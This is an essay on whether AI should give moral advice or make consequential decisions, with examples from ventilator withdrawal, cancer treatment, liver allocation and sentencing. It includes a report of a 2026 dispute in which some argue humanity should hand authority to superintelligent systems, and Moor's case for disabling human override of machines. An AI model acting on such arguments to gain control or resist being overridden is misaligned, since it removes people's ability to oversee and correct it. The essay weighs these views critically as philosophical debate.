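This answers the charge that models overlook moral considerations when asked to list them, but it is weaker evidence about their judgement. Mistral 7B, a small and old model, captured 86% of the philosophers' points, more than the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the task can't be a good measure of what makes one adviser wiser than another. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a checklist shows knowledge, and that organising the points into a reasonable answer is a different ability. Almost any model could mention the earlier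 wishes of the man on the ventilator, his chance of recovery and his family's distress, but it is harder to decide what to do when these conflict.

Written dilemmas are also easier than real cases because someone has already picked out the facts that matter, while a patient's file includes many that don't. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov et al., 2025) mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details and found that several models became significantly worse than people at picking them out. More recent evidence is more encouraging. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant noise to cases and found that eight models listed a different number of relevant features, but the content of their lists hardly changed.

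In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), the bioethicist Larry Churchill argues that people learn to recognise ethical problems through emotion, habit and correction by mentors, and that a machine could reason superbly yet miss the problem in front of it. A machine may not need to learn this as people do, for reasons like those Semler gives about feeling. But Churchill is right that the ability to notice a problem should be tested separately.

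In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives acceptable answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. A model that has only learned the usual answers may fail when a case looks familiar but differs in one important respect. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem.

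Haas and colleagues propose combining tests that try to expose imitation with tests that look for evidence of competence. The test that Semler's account suggested for the ward system does some of both. It checks whether the system's recommendation changes when the patient's wishes change, and stays the same when only the wording of his record changes.

Haas and colleagues also draw attention to moral pluralism. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a language model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks without holding any of them consistently. This could be useful in a hospital whose patients have different religions, if the system adopts each patient's outlook. If it adopts whichever outlook the doctor's phrasing suggests, its advice will mostly repeat her own opinion.

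### What an unconscious patient would have wanted

Doctors can turn part of the moral question about the ventilator into a factual one by asking what the man would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgement, and the person who applies it, usually a relative, is called a surrogate. To measure how well surrogates do, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to someone who can still speak for himself, ask which treatments he would want, and ask his surrogate to predict his answers.

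David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted which treatment the patient would want 68% of the time, while guessing between two options would be right half the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better, and neither did those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

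A year later the same researchers proposed a simple rule that assumes a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that he will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. On existing data, the rule predicted patients' preferences about as well as surrogates did. It would not automatically favour continuing treatment for the man on the ventilator, because his 5% chance is of regaining consciousness, and he might wake without those abilities.

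Annette Rid and Wendler later suggested a "patient preference predictor" that would use surveys to estimate what people of the patient's age, sex and background tend to want. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected that the predictor relies only on statistics about a group. Even if 80% of men like the patient would refuse long-term ventilation, that fact has no connection with anything the patient himself valued.

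Brian Earp and colleagues tried to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed training a language model on a patient's emails, social media posts and records of earlier treatment decisions, so that it could predict his choice partly from his own values and reasons. The proposal is attractive for patients who left no instructions and have no close relatives. But the prediction could be wrong, because what a healthy man writes to his friends may be a poor guide to what he would want after a cardiac arrest.

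In an early test, *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations for Surrogate and Proxy Decisions* (2024), Victoria Nolan and colleagues invented 50 incapacitated patients and gave each several sets of values. Three experts rated how well a language model's recommendations reflected those values, and the average was 3.58 out of 5. This is promising, but invented patients have no real preferences for the model to get right. A stronger test would repeat the design of the surrogate studies with real people whose answers the model has not seen. It should also ask each question both ways, such as whether to keep a ventilator on and whether to turn it off, to check whether the model is biased toward keeping it on.

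Even if a personal predictor passed this test and was right 85% of the time, many people would object that a correct prediction is not the patient's own decision. If a woman knows exactly how her husband would vote and fills in his ballot while he is asleep, he has not voted. Choosing for oneself includes being able to reconsider, which a prediction does not provide.

The objection is sound, but it applies to relatives too. The man cannot decide, so someone has to act on a guess about what he would want, and it seems wrong to prefer a worse guess just because a person made it. But he may have wanted his wife to decide, even if she sometimes gets it wrong. Some patients care more about who decides than about which treatment they receive, and a predictor that covers only treatments will miss this. The best use of an accurate predictor may therefore be to give its estimate, with the evidence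 behind it, to the person he would have trusted. Nobody needs a prediction if he clearly refused ventilation while he was able to decide.

### Taking a machine's word for it

Suppose a future system passes all these tests and gives better moral advice than most doctors. Alison Hills, whose test of moral understanding Semler uses, described a problem with following such advice in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend and believes him when he says it is. Hills allows that Eleanor may then know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she couldn't explain it or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. If she gives up meat, she does the right thing without acting on the reasons that make it right.

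Relying on someone else's moral judgement raises a worry that taking a pharmacist's word about a dose does not. Hills thinks morality is different because a good person not only avoids wrong actions but also responds to the reasons against them. A doctor who withdraws a patient's ventilator only because a reliable system labelled it the right thing to do may have done right by him. But she could not give his family the reasons, so her lack of understanding is also a failure of answerability.

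People defer to others on moral questions, often sensibly. A new doctor who knows that she is too quick to give up on elderly patients may do well to trust an older colleague, and hospitals set up ethics committees partly because one tired person at a bedside can judge badly. Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that there is nothing inherently wrong with taking moral advice. David Enoch goes further in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). If a doctor knows that someone else is more likely to be right but follows her own judgement anyway, she exposes her patient to a greater risk of being wronged for the sake of her own moral achievement. This is a strong reply where the patient's life is at stake, because the doctor's moral understanding, though valuable, doesn't justify the added risk to the patient.

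Hills can accept much of this, because she distinguishes deferring to someone from taking advice. A person who takes advice treats it as a reason to think again, and can come to understand the matter better. A language model can support this, since it can explain its recommendation and answer objections. If the doctor understands the explanation and agrees with it, she can give the family her own reasons. The experiments with GPT-4 suggest a danger, because fluent moral prose persuades people whether or not the system would have said the same about an equivalent case.

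Enoch's argument also requires the doctor to know that the adviser is more reliable than she is. She has usually seen a wise friend or a committee handle other cases and change their minds for good reasons. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals to build moral expertise into machines assume that such expertise exists, which philosophers dispute. Even if it does, a machine's popularity with readers would be weak evidence that the machine has it. Consistent verdicts across reworded and unfamiliar cases would be better evidence, but the published tests do not yet show that models give them dependably. For now, a doctor has good reason to ask a model what she might have overlooked, but much less reason to withdraw a ventilator because the model recommends it.

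## Whether choosing values and goals must stay with people

Better models might remove these doubts about moral advice from machines, but Joseph Weizenbaum, whose exchange with Moor came up earlier, had an objection that he thought no improvement could answer. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. According to *The Limits of Computation*, it startled him how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. His case against giving computers the decisions of judges and psychiatrists, in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, goes roughly like this:

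1. A judge or psychiatrist must decide on a basis that fits the human situation of the person concerned.
2. A computer's intelligence, however it acquires it, is alien to human concerns.
3. So a computer decides such cases on a basis that no human being should accept, even when its decision is correct.
4. So people ought not to give computers these decisions.

Readers often sum up the book as a contrast between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a kind of calculation, which someone could in principle program. Choosing takes judgement, which also draws on emotion and experience. A program might decide that a four-year sentence minimises the risk that a burglar reoffends, but a judge has to choose how to weigh that risk against mercy.

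Weizenbaum also worried about who answers for the result. In 1972 he wrote that nobody is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. Naming a person who must answer for the system would help with this, but his main objection would remain.

Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician visiting a community may make better medical decisions than anyone who lives there. Likewise, a computer never has a bacterial infection but may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also complained that Weizenbaum never explained what he meant by the "bases" of a decision. If he meant the computer's internal workings, he had not shown why they must be unacceptable. If he meant the justifications it could offer, people can read and judge those.

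The example of the physician works well for infections, because doctor and patient both want a cure. It is less convincing for a psychiatrist who has to say when grief has become an illness, since an outsider may not share the community's idea of what counts as getting better. But Weizenbaum's second premise looks weaker than it did in 1976, because language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about guilt, illness and loss. This gives them only second-hand acquaintance with these things, but most judges' acquaintance with prison is also second-hand. Moor seems right that a machine could become competent at such decisions, though it remains an open question whether a competent machine should also choose the goals they serve.

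### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor looked for a rule that would bar computers from making some decisions even if they became competent to make them. He considered three rules and rejected them all.

The first rule was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. A computer could competently decide which shoe someone puts on first in the morning, but this would be a pointless intrusion. Yet if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than people's did, Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people wanted to decide themselves. This argument is persuasive when those people are doctors who enjoy diagnosis, but less so when a patient wants to decide about her own body, because she may refuse a treatment that would save her life.

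The second rule was that computers should never make decisions people can make more competently. Moor's exceptions were the dull or dangerous jobs mentioned earlier, such as factory work and long space voyages. The third rule was that people must always be able to override a computer. Moor imagined that computers drive cars much more safely than people do, and that accidents soar whenever someone overrides them. In that case it might be better to make overriding impossible. The bail judges mostly did no better than chance when they overrode an algorithm, which suggests that the example is not far-fetched.

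In all three counterexamples, breaking the rule produces much better consequences. Moor said he regarded computer decision-making as a means, which we should use wherever it serves our goals and values better than the alternative. Someone who thinks a judge's decision matters for more than its consequences can therefore reject his approach without disputing any of his examples.

An approach like this needs goals, and Moor's only firm rule was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which have priority. He had in mind goals such as promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. We judge every other decision by these goals, and we have no further goals by which to judge them. If a computer could change them, it might promote the welfare of computers at our expense, and we would have lost the standard by which to object.

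Moor thought that leaving the choice of values and goals to people would restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. He was more worried that people would stop asking whether a computer was competent and why it was better to use one. He expected economic pressure to discourage these questions, and a hospital that has already paid for a system has a reason not to ask them.

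### Values inside ordinary decisions

Moor's limit on computers setting priorities covers more than he suggests. Everyone on the ward may agree that survival and comfort both matter, and still disagree about whether a 5% chance of waking justifies more weeks on a ventilator. They disagree about priorities, and a system that proposes withdrawing the ventilator favours one side. Deborah Johnson, who had argued that designers build their purposes into computers, objects to Moor on similar grounds. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) suggests that we cannot leave values to people alone, as he wanted, because values are intertwined with computer decision-making.

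For example, Wang (2025) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a self-driving car's planning software typically scores each possible path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests. Nobody claims that the weights are a considered ethical view, but they help determine how much risk a cyclist bears so that a passenger arrives sooner.

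Moor could reply that people still chose these weights, even if carelessly. A machine that applies a priority has not necessarily chosen it. Wang's other main example shows how people can choose more deliberately. A donor's liver that is sent further may reach a sicker patient, but the journey can damage the organ. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for American transplants, including one that ranks patients by urgency minus a penalty for distance. They discarded any rule that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and left the choice among the rest to transplant policymakers. Once policymakers choose a rule, software can rank the patients for each liver without setting any priorities of its own.

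So people can still hold a version of Moor's line despite Johnson's objection, where the trade-off is visible and someone with authority has approved it. This is much harder with a language model, which has no separate setting for the value of comfort. The bias towards inaction described in the previous section seems to be a priority that nobody chose, and researchers found it only by testing finished models.

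### Choices with no better option

A liver allocation policy needs a fixed penalty for distance, but there may be no correct figure for people to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks many choices are like this. She calls a choice hard when the options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She describes such options as "on a par".

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer can have treatment A, which would give her about 18 months with unpleasant side effects, or treatment B, which would give her about 12 months in much more comfort. She understands both and has thought about them carefully, and neither seems better to her. To test whether they are equally good, her doctor offers A+, which has the same side effects as A but would give her two more weeks of life. A+ is clearly better than A, but she still does not find it better than B. If A and B had been equally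 good, any improvement to A would have made it the better choice, so they were not equally good.

This is the small-improvement test. It creates a problem for any system that gives each option a single score, *s*. Since neither A nor B is better, the system must score them equally. Since A+ is better than A, it must have a higher score. Therefore

*s*(A+) > *s*(A) = *s*(B),

and the system ranks A+ above B, which the patient does not. More accurate scores would not help, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal.

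The obvious objection is that one treatment is better for her and she doesn't know which. Some philosophers think all hard choices are like this, though Wang calls this a minority view. Chang replies with cases where ignorance seems impossible. Someone who has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet may find neither tastier, even after adding whipped cream to the pie. It would be strange to say she is mistaken about which one she finds tastier. The reply is less decisive for the cancer patient, who can't experience the next 18 months before choosing. But it is hard to believe there is always an exact number of extra weeks at which A becomes better.

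The options are not beyond comparison either. If A offered ten years instead of 18 months, she might choose it without hesitation.

### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from Chang's theory that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. Developers train a machine-learning system with an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. When options are on a par, no such number represents them correctly. He sees this as a limit in principle that neither more data nor a cleverer system would remove.

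Goodman also doubts that machines can learn what we value by watching what we choose. If the patient picks B, she may not have preferred comfort to six months of life until she chose, or she may have picked B arbitrarily. Wang makes the same point about training AI on people's choices. If 55% of earlier patients took A, a system could learn to recommend A, even though for most of them neither option was better.

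Goodman's main example is fairness, which in bail decisions concerns what a risk score should mean for defendants of different races. A score of 30% should presumably mean the same risk in both groups. It also seems fair that, among defendants who would return to court, the average score should be the same for both groups, and likewise among those who would not return. Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the bail study, proved with other colleagues that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only in special cases. Goodman concludes that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit themselves to one. He calls delegating such choices to AI "unconscionable".

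The proof shows that a court must give something up, but not that the definitions are on a par, since there may be good reasons to prefer one of them for bail. Goodman's general argument also infers too much about what a trained system can do from how developers train it. Training may use a single number to measure how well a language model imitates careful advisers. If those advisers sometimes say that neither treatment is better, the model can learn to give that answer too. Wang, who shares many of Goodman's conclusions, criticises him and Chang for not addressing this ability, although Goodman wrote before ChatGPT existed.

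### Whether a machine can notice a hard choice

Wang separates two problems that Goodman treats as one. The *identification problem* is that current AI agents cannot tell a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference. The *resolution problem* is that even an agent that could tell them apart would be unable to form a preference by deliberating, which people can sometimes do.

Designers can avoid single scores by having a system list every option that no other option beats in all respects. A and B would both be on the list. But so would a treatment that offered only one day of life and had very slightly milder side effects than B, even though hardly anyone would hesitate to reject it. The list therefore can't show which choices are hard.

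Wang proposes combining several scoring models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If all of them favour the same option, the system prefers it. If they disagree, it reports a hard choice. For the two treatments, suppose that comfort has a rating out of ten, and that each model calculates

score = months of life + *k* × comfort,

where *k* is how many months one point of comfort is worth. Suppose also that any value of *k* from 1 to 2 is reasonable.

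| Treatment | Months | Comfort | Score if *k* = 1 | Score if *k* = 1.5 | Score if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 4 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| A+ | 18.5 | 4 | 22.5 | 24.5 | 26.5 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 20 | 24 | 28 |

A system that used only *k* = 1.5 would score A and B equally, then choose A+ because of the extra two weeks. If it used all three models, the first would rank A higher and the third would rank B higher, even with the extra two weeks. A large improvement would remove this conflict. If A gave 21 months, it would score 25, 27 and 29, and beat B in every model.

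So a machine made entirely of single-score models could in principle recognise a hard choice, and Goodman's limit seems to apply more to one way of building AI than to AI in general. Wang has not built or tested such a system. People would also have to choose the range for *k*. The system will miss hard choices if the range is too narrow and find them everywhere if it is too wide, so Moor's line would apply to the range.

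Wang is sceptical that language models already recognise hard choices. They can label a choice as hard and explain why, but Wang thinks they are playing the part of someone deciding. Wang found no study showing that they could tell a hard choice from uncertainty or a tie. A doctor might not care whether the model really found the choice hard, as long as its warning was accurate. Researchers could check the accuracy of such warnings by giving models the small-improvement test on many pairs of treatments. They would also have to vary the order and wording, since a model that tends to pick the first option could appear to pass.

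### Handing the choice back

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should learn to recognise hard choices and, in words that Wang quotes, "halt" and "await human input". She does not want to forbid machines to make choices for us. She points out that banks' algorithms have long decided who gets a mortgage, and she doubts that anyone could enforce a ban.

She also explains why the machine should not toss a coin. She thinks that in a hard choice something about the options themselves forbids picking at random, which is not so when we are uncertain which option is better or cannot compare them at all. Wang disagrees about minor cases, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, where tossing a coin seems fine. Chang is surely right about the cancer patient, at least if the hospital tosses the coin without asking the patient.

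Halting is practical when there is time. The patient can take a few days, but a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. Wang adds that we have long let ordinary software make choices for us without requiring it to identify the hard ones, so a machine's inability to identify them is not enough to condemn it.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, consider whether designers could make such choices in advance. They think this would only move the problem, because a robot programmed always to prefer one kind of option to another would no longer recognise that choice as hard, and new hard choices would arise when the rejected option improved a little. For example, a hospital that always preferred comfort would soon face a new hard choice when the other treatment offered a patient an extra year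 of life.

### Whether only people can commit themselves

Chang thinks that when the reasons on each side don't settle a hard choice, a person can commit to one option and so give herself a new reason for it. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she gives the example of someone choosing between law and philosophy. Once he commits to philosophy, he has more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer. She adds that machines, however sophisticated, cannot do this for us.

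Laitinen and Sahlgren think that a machine cannot commit itself to anything. They compare commitments to promises and contracts, which create reasons only because the person making them has a certain authority. In their view, robots have no will and no such authority, so a robot can pick an option but cannot commit itself to it. Wang instead argues that resolving a hard choice means changing one's own objectives. Some AI systems already adjust their objectives a little, but only using methods that people designed for human purposes.

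Neither explanation rules out every possible machine. People's objectives also come from upbringing and evolution. Wang replies that no higher authority usually directs how people change their objectives, but this describes people's circumstances more than their abilities. An AI agent with a memory could record a commitment to favour comfort when treatments are on a par, give this as its reason in later cases and refuse to abandon it for a small gain. That is at least part of what a committed person does. Whether the agent lacks anything a committed person has depends on whether it wants or intends anything, and Semler and Véliz disagreed on that point. The claim that choosing values and goals must stay with people is plausible for current systems but unproven for future ones.

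However, the case for leaving hard choices to people does not depend on it. Even if a machine could commit itself to comfort, that commitment would give only the machine a reason to choose B, not the patient. Chang makes a similar point about parents who pick their child's career. Even if the career is a good one, the child becomes the person they wanted instead of making himself who he is. The cancer patient has the same complaint against anyone who chooses for her, including her doctor.

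The advice to leave hard choices to people is therefore too vague. The choice between A and B belongs to the patient, so a system should not hand it to her oncologist. Decisions about how to allocate livers belong to whoever has authority to set policy for everyone waiting. The man on the ventilator can't commit himself to anything now, and neither a doctor nor a machine can do it for him, so the choice is best left to the person he would have trusted with it.

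Wang also gives reasons not to build machines that can resolve hard choices, even if we could. A machine that revised its own objectives might come to pursue ones we reject, and its decisions would be harder to explain. On the other hand, Wang thinks that if we ever hold machines accountable, we could hold one accountable for a hard choice only if it had resolved that choice, because an agent that picks at random does not have to account fully for the result.

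### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to machines. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their argument resembles Moor's about overriding cars. They say that once machines demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing them control would be irrational or even unethical.

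Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that where lives and safety are at stake, people should want AI to take over. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

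Anthropic's rivals objected to the general idea without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

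Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused the Axios report of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task. According to Mills, he gave driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as examples of such tasks, and said that automating more of them was clearly desirable in many cases. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks.

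His remark about life-critical cases is compatible with his denial if he meant decisions such as when a car should brake. He offered the imagined economy only as a possibility, but it is harder to classify as a task because deciding what to reward in people comes close to governing them. Amodei complained in turn that his rivals repeat slogans about human control without building anything different. The slogans could still be right even if that is a fair criticism of the companies, as it may be.

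His distinction is close to Moor's, and Johnson's objection applies to it too. Designing a cancer drug fits the distinction well, because nearly everyone agrees on what the drug should do, and regulators can check whether it does. Driving fits less well, because the software also distributes risk between passengers and cyclists. A system that withdrew ventilators on every ward would be setting the priority between survival and comfort for thousands of patients. It would in effect be making policy on a question that no democratic process had asked it to decide, even though each withdrawal is a single task with a beginning and an end, which a machine could apparently take over without governing anyone.

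The rivals' side also has a weakness. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, says that much of the AI industry silently agrees that machines will displace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson (2026), he thinks they agree because it seems inevitable, not because they think it good. Believing that something is inevitable is no reason to want it. But if hospitals and courts adopt such systems one task at a time, each for a sensible local reason, nobody may ever be asked to approve the handover.

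## What a person is owed when a decision changes their life

Someone could object to a machine's decision even if the public had approved the machine and it made no mistakes. Suppose a court has convicted a man of burglary, and the correct sentence is four years in prison. A human judge could hear him and impose that sentence, or a machine could impose it after processing the same evidence and arguments. He would serve the same time in the same prison either way, so if the machine's sentence wrongs him, the wrong must lie in how the court reached it.

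Many people would say that it doesn't wrong the burglar at all. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks courts could in principle replace judges with AI once expert lawyers found its written judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, objects that debates about AI judges focus too much on outputs and too little on process. He points out that we have reason to choose our own life partner even if our parents would choose better. That example explains why process can matter to the person making a decision, but the burglar isn't making one, so his complaint needs a different basis.

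### Deciding for the right reasons

One possible complaint comes from the ethics of war. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to autonomous weapons even if they make the same choices as a good soldier. Applied to sentencing, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who makes a grave moral decision about a person should make it for the right reasons.
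2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
3. So it is wrong to let a machine make such a decision, even if the decision is correct.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with examples of bad soldiers. A racist may enlist because he wants to kill members of some ethnic group, and a sociopath may not care whom he harms. Even if both obey the laws of war, we would be uneasy about sending them to fight. Armies cannot screen out every sociopath, but recruiting them as a matter of policy would be much worse. Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons would be similar to such a policy.

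The machine is more like the sociopath than the racist. A racist judge who gives the burglar the correct sentence still wrongs him by holding him in contempt, and a machine holds nobody in contempt. But much of our unease about the sociopath probably comes from fear of what he will do when nobody is watching, and that fear doesn't apply in the burglar's case.

The second premise is also disputed. Purves and colleagues think that treating something as a reason requires attitudes that AI cannot have. Semler's robot, which responds to moral reasons without feeling anything, would be a counterexample if anyone could build it.

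Human officials don't always decide for good reasons either. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that trial judges often reject objections without giving reasons, and that the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals in the same way. A judge sentencing her thirtieth burglar of the month may give him four years because that is what burglars get. If four years is correct, few people would say she has wronged him. Huq adds that a machine's decisions do have reasons behind them, which people supplied when they chose its data and what it should predict. But these reasons, like the hospital's reasons for trusting the ward system, are general and do not concern this man in particular.

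A more modest version of the complaint is harder to dismiss. Tasioulas describes an image classifier that usually told wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by checking for snow in the picture. If a machine gave the burglar four years because of his postcode, he could complain that his sentence matched the law only by luck. A persuasive explanation written afterwards would not answer his complaint if the reasons it gave had played no part in the decision.

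This is a good reason not to use a machine that bases sentences on the wrong facts, but it doesn't rule out one that uses the right facts. The burglar could make the same complaint about a human judge who sentenced him based on his postcode. Purves and colleagues also accept that their objection can be outweighed, for instance if machines make far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

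The argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) focuses more directly on the person whose life is at stake. It uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which everyone deserves simply as a person. A burglar deserves it as much as anyone, even though he may have done nothing to earn admiration.

1. Everyone deserves recognition respect.
2. When a decision goes to the core of someone's life, respecting them requires somebody to bear its moral weight, which means endorsing the decision as their own while appreciating what it will do to this person.
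3. A machine cannot bear this weight.
4. So a machine that makes such a decision denies the person respect, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka thinks the failure is especially serious where someone already has a duty to the person affected, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. A judge who merely reads out a sentence chosen by a machine does not fulfil that duty, because she has not made the judgment her own. How she reviews the machine's proposal determines whether approving it makes the judgment hers (see the next section).

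Susienka worries partly that a machine would treat the burglar as a statistic. But judges generalise too, for instance when they assume that a young man with two previous convictions will probably offend again. Huq uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to show when generalising matters. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now, and so does a friend who walks past and looks at it. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was just unlucky, but something was wrong with the friend's eyesight or the light.

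Before we blame someone for what he has done, we want evidence about him in particular, such as an eyewitness account. It would be outrageous to convict a man of burglary because nine-tenths of the people on his street are burglars. But nobody can witness in advance what a prisoner will do after release, so judges and machines both have to rely on generalisations to predict it. A machine could also take individual evidence into account, since it could read the witness statements.

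Another objection is that many judges don't feel much of the weight of their decisions either. In a busy court, a defendant may get a few minutes with a judge who barely looks up. The legal theorist Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare sentencing by AI with what courts do now, not with an ideal they never reach. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter that replies to him, argues that we need some ideal to know whether a change is an improvement. Both points seem right. If respect requires a judge's attention, a hurried judge shows too little respect, and giving judges fewer cases might be a better remedy than giving the cases to a machine. But a court that refuses to do either cannot defend its use of human judges by appealing to respect that its defendants do not receive.

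Huq also doubts that dignity always favours a human decision. A person applying for welfare may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through her failings, and the stranger may take a dislike to her. She might prefer a machine because it won't judge her. Susienka concedes that people who have suffered biased treatment may want a machine to decide, and would not stop them. This concession weakens her argument considerably. If a defendant has good reason to expect a harsher sentence from a human judge because of his race, it would be strange to insist on a human judge out of respect for him.

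Her argument is most convincing where the decision also passes judgement on someone. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, contrasts sentencing with cancer diagnosis, where we may not mind whether a person or a machine reaches the answer as long as it is accurate. A sentence, unlike a diagnosis, criticises the person who receives it. It tells a burglar, on behalf of his community, that he did wrong, and it seems reasonable for him to want to hear this from someone who can answer for it. The officials who bought the machine can answer for using it, but as Tasioulas says, they are answerable in a more distant way than a judge is for her own decision about one man.

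Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions lose something themselves, because having to apply a law to actual people keeps them asking whether it is just. For example, a judge who must send a shoplifter to prison for decades under a harsh repeat-offender law may start to campaign against it. If a machine passed the same sentence, nobody would feel responsible for it. This is a reason to keep people involved in sentencing for the sake of the legal system, but it would not give the burglar a complaint about his own correct sentence.

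### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, think what matters is whether the person deciding could be on the receiving end. Jurors can recognize that they might one day be defendants themselves. On this view, a community that judges its members this way governs itself.

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way.
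2. A machine judge could never stand trial or go to prison.
3. So a machine should not judge people, even if it would judge them better.

They accept an odd consequence of this, which is that courts will be ready for robot judges once they have robot defendants.

Many human judges do not meet this standard. A citizen who decides asylum claims cannot be deported, and an adult who sentences teenagers will never be sentenced as one. These judges can also decide very differently from one another. Tasioulas cites a study of the American asylum system, which assigned cases to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant assigned to the first judge would get little comfort from the judge being human.

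Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role reversal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. Fairness is presumably one such end, since people have a reason to judge fairly if others will judge them by the same standards. Legislators who approve a sentencing machine would have a similar reason to want it to be fair if it could also sentence them and their children. But this would not reproduce a juror's fellow feeling, which may be what many defendants hope for.

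In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect fellow feeling with mercy, which they say cannot be automated even in principle. Whether they are right depends on what mercy is. As Tasioulas notes, sentencing guidelines can treat repentance as a ground for leniency, and a machine could follow such a guideline. If mercy also requires compassion, an unfeeling machine cannot show mercy even when it gives a lighter sentence.

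Both the judge and the machine gave the burglar the full four years, so neither showed him mercy. At most, the judge gave him a chance of it. He might value that chance, but a judge can be moved to harshness as well as leniency. Huq adds that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it.

### Relationships and responsibility

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that we should prefer a human for some decisions, although she has also argued that an unfeeling machine could be a genuine moral agent. She rejects a view she calls Indifference, on which there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to an unconscious one as the decision-maker. Indifference is tempting because we would have no preference between two equally competent human doctors, and preferring a human to an equally competent machine may look like prejudice in favour of our own species.

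1. Some moral decisions belong to a relationship, or carry a form of responsibility, that requires more than moral agency.
2. An unconscious machine has no emotions, and nobody can harm or wrong it.
3. These differences affect what relationships it can have and what responsibility it can take on.
4. So there is sometimes reason to prefer a human decision-maker, even if the machine is an equally good moral agent.

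Semler does not claim that people make better moral decisions. Her position is also not a prejudice about species, since her reasons would not count against a conscious machine.

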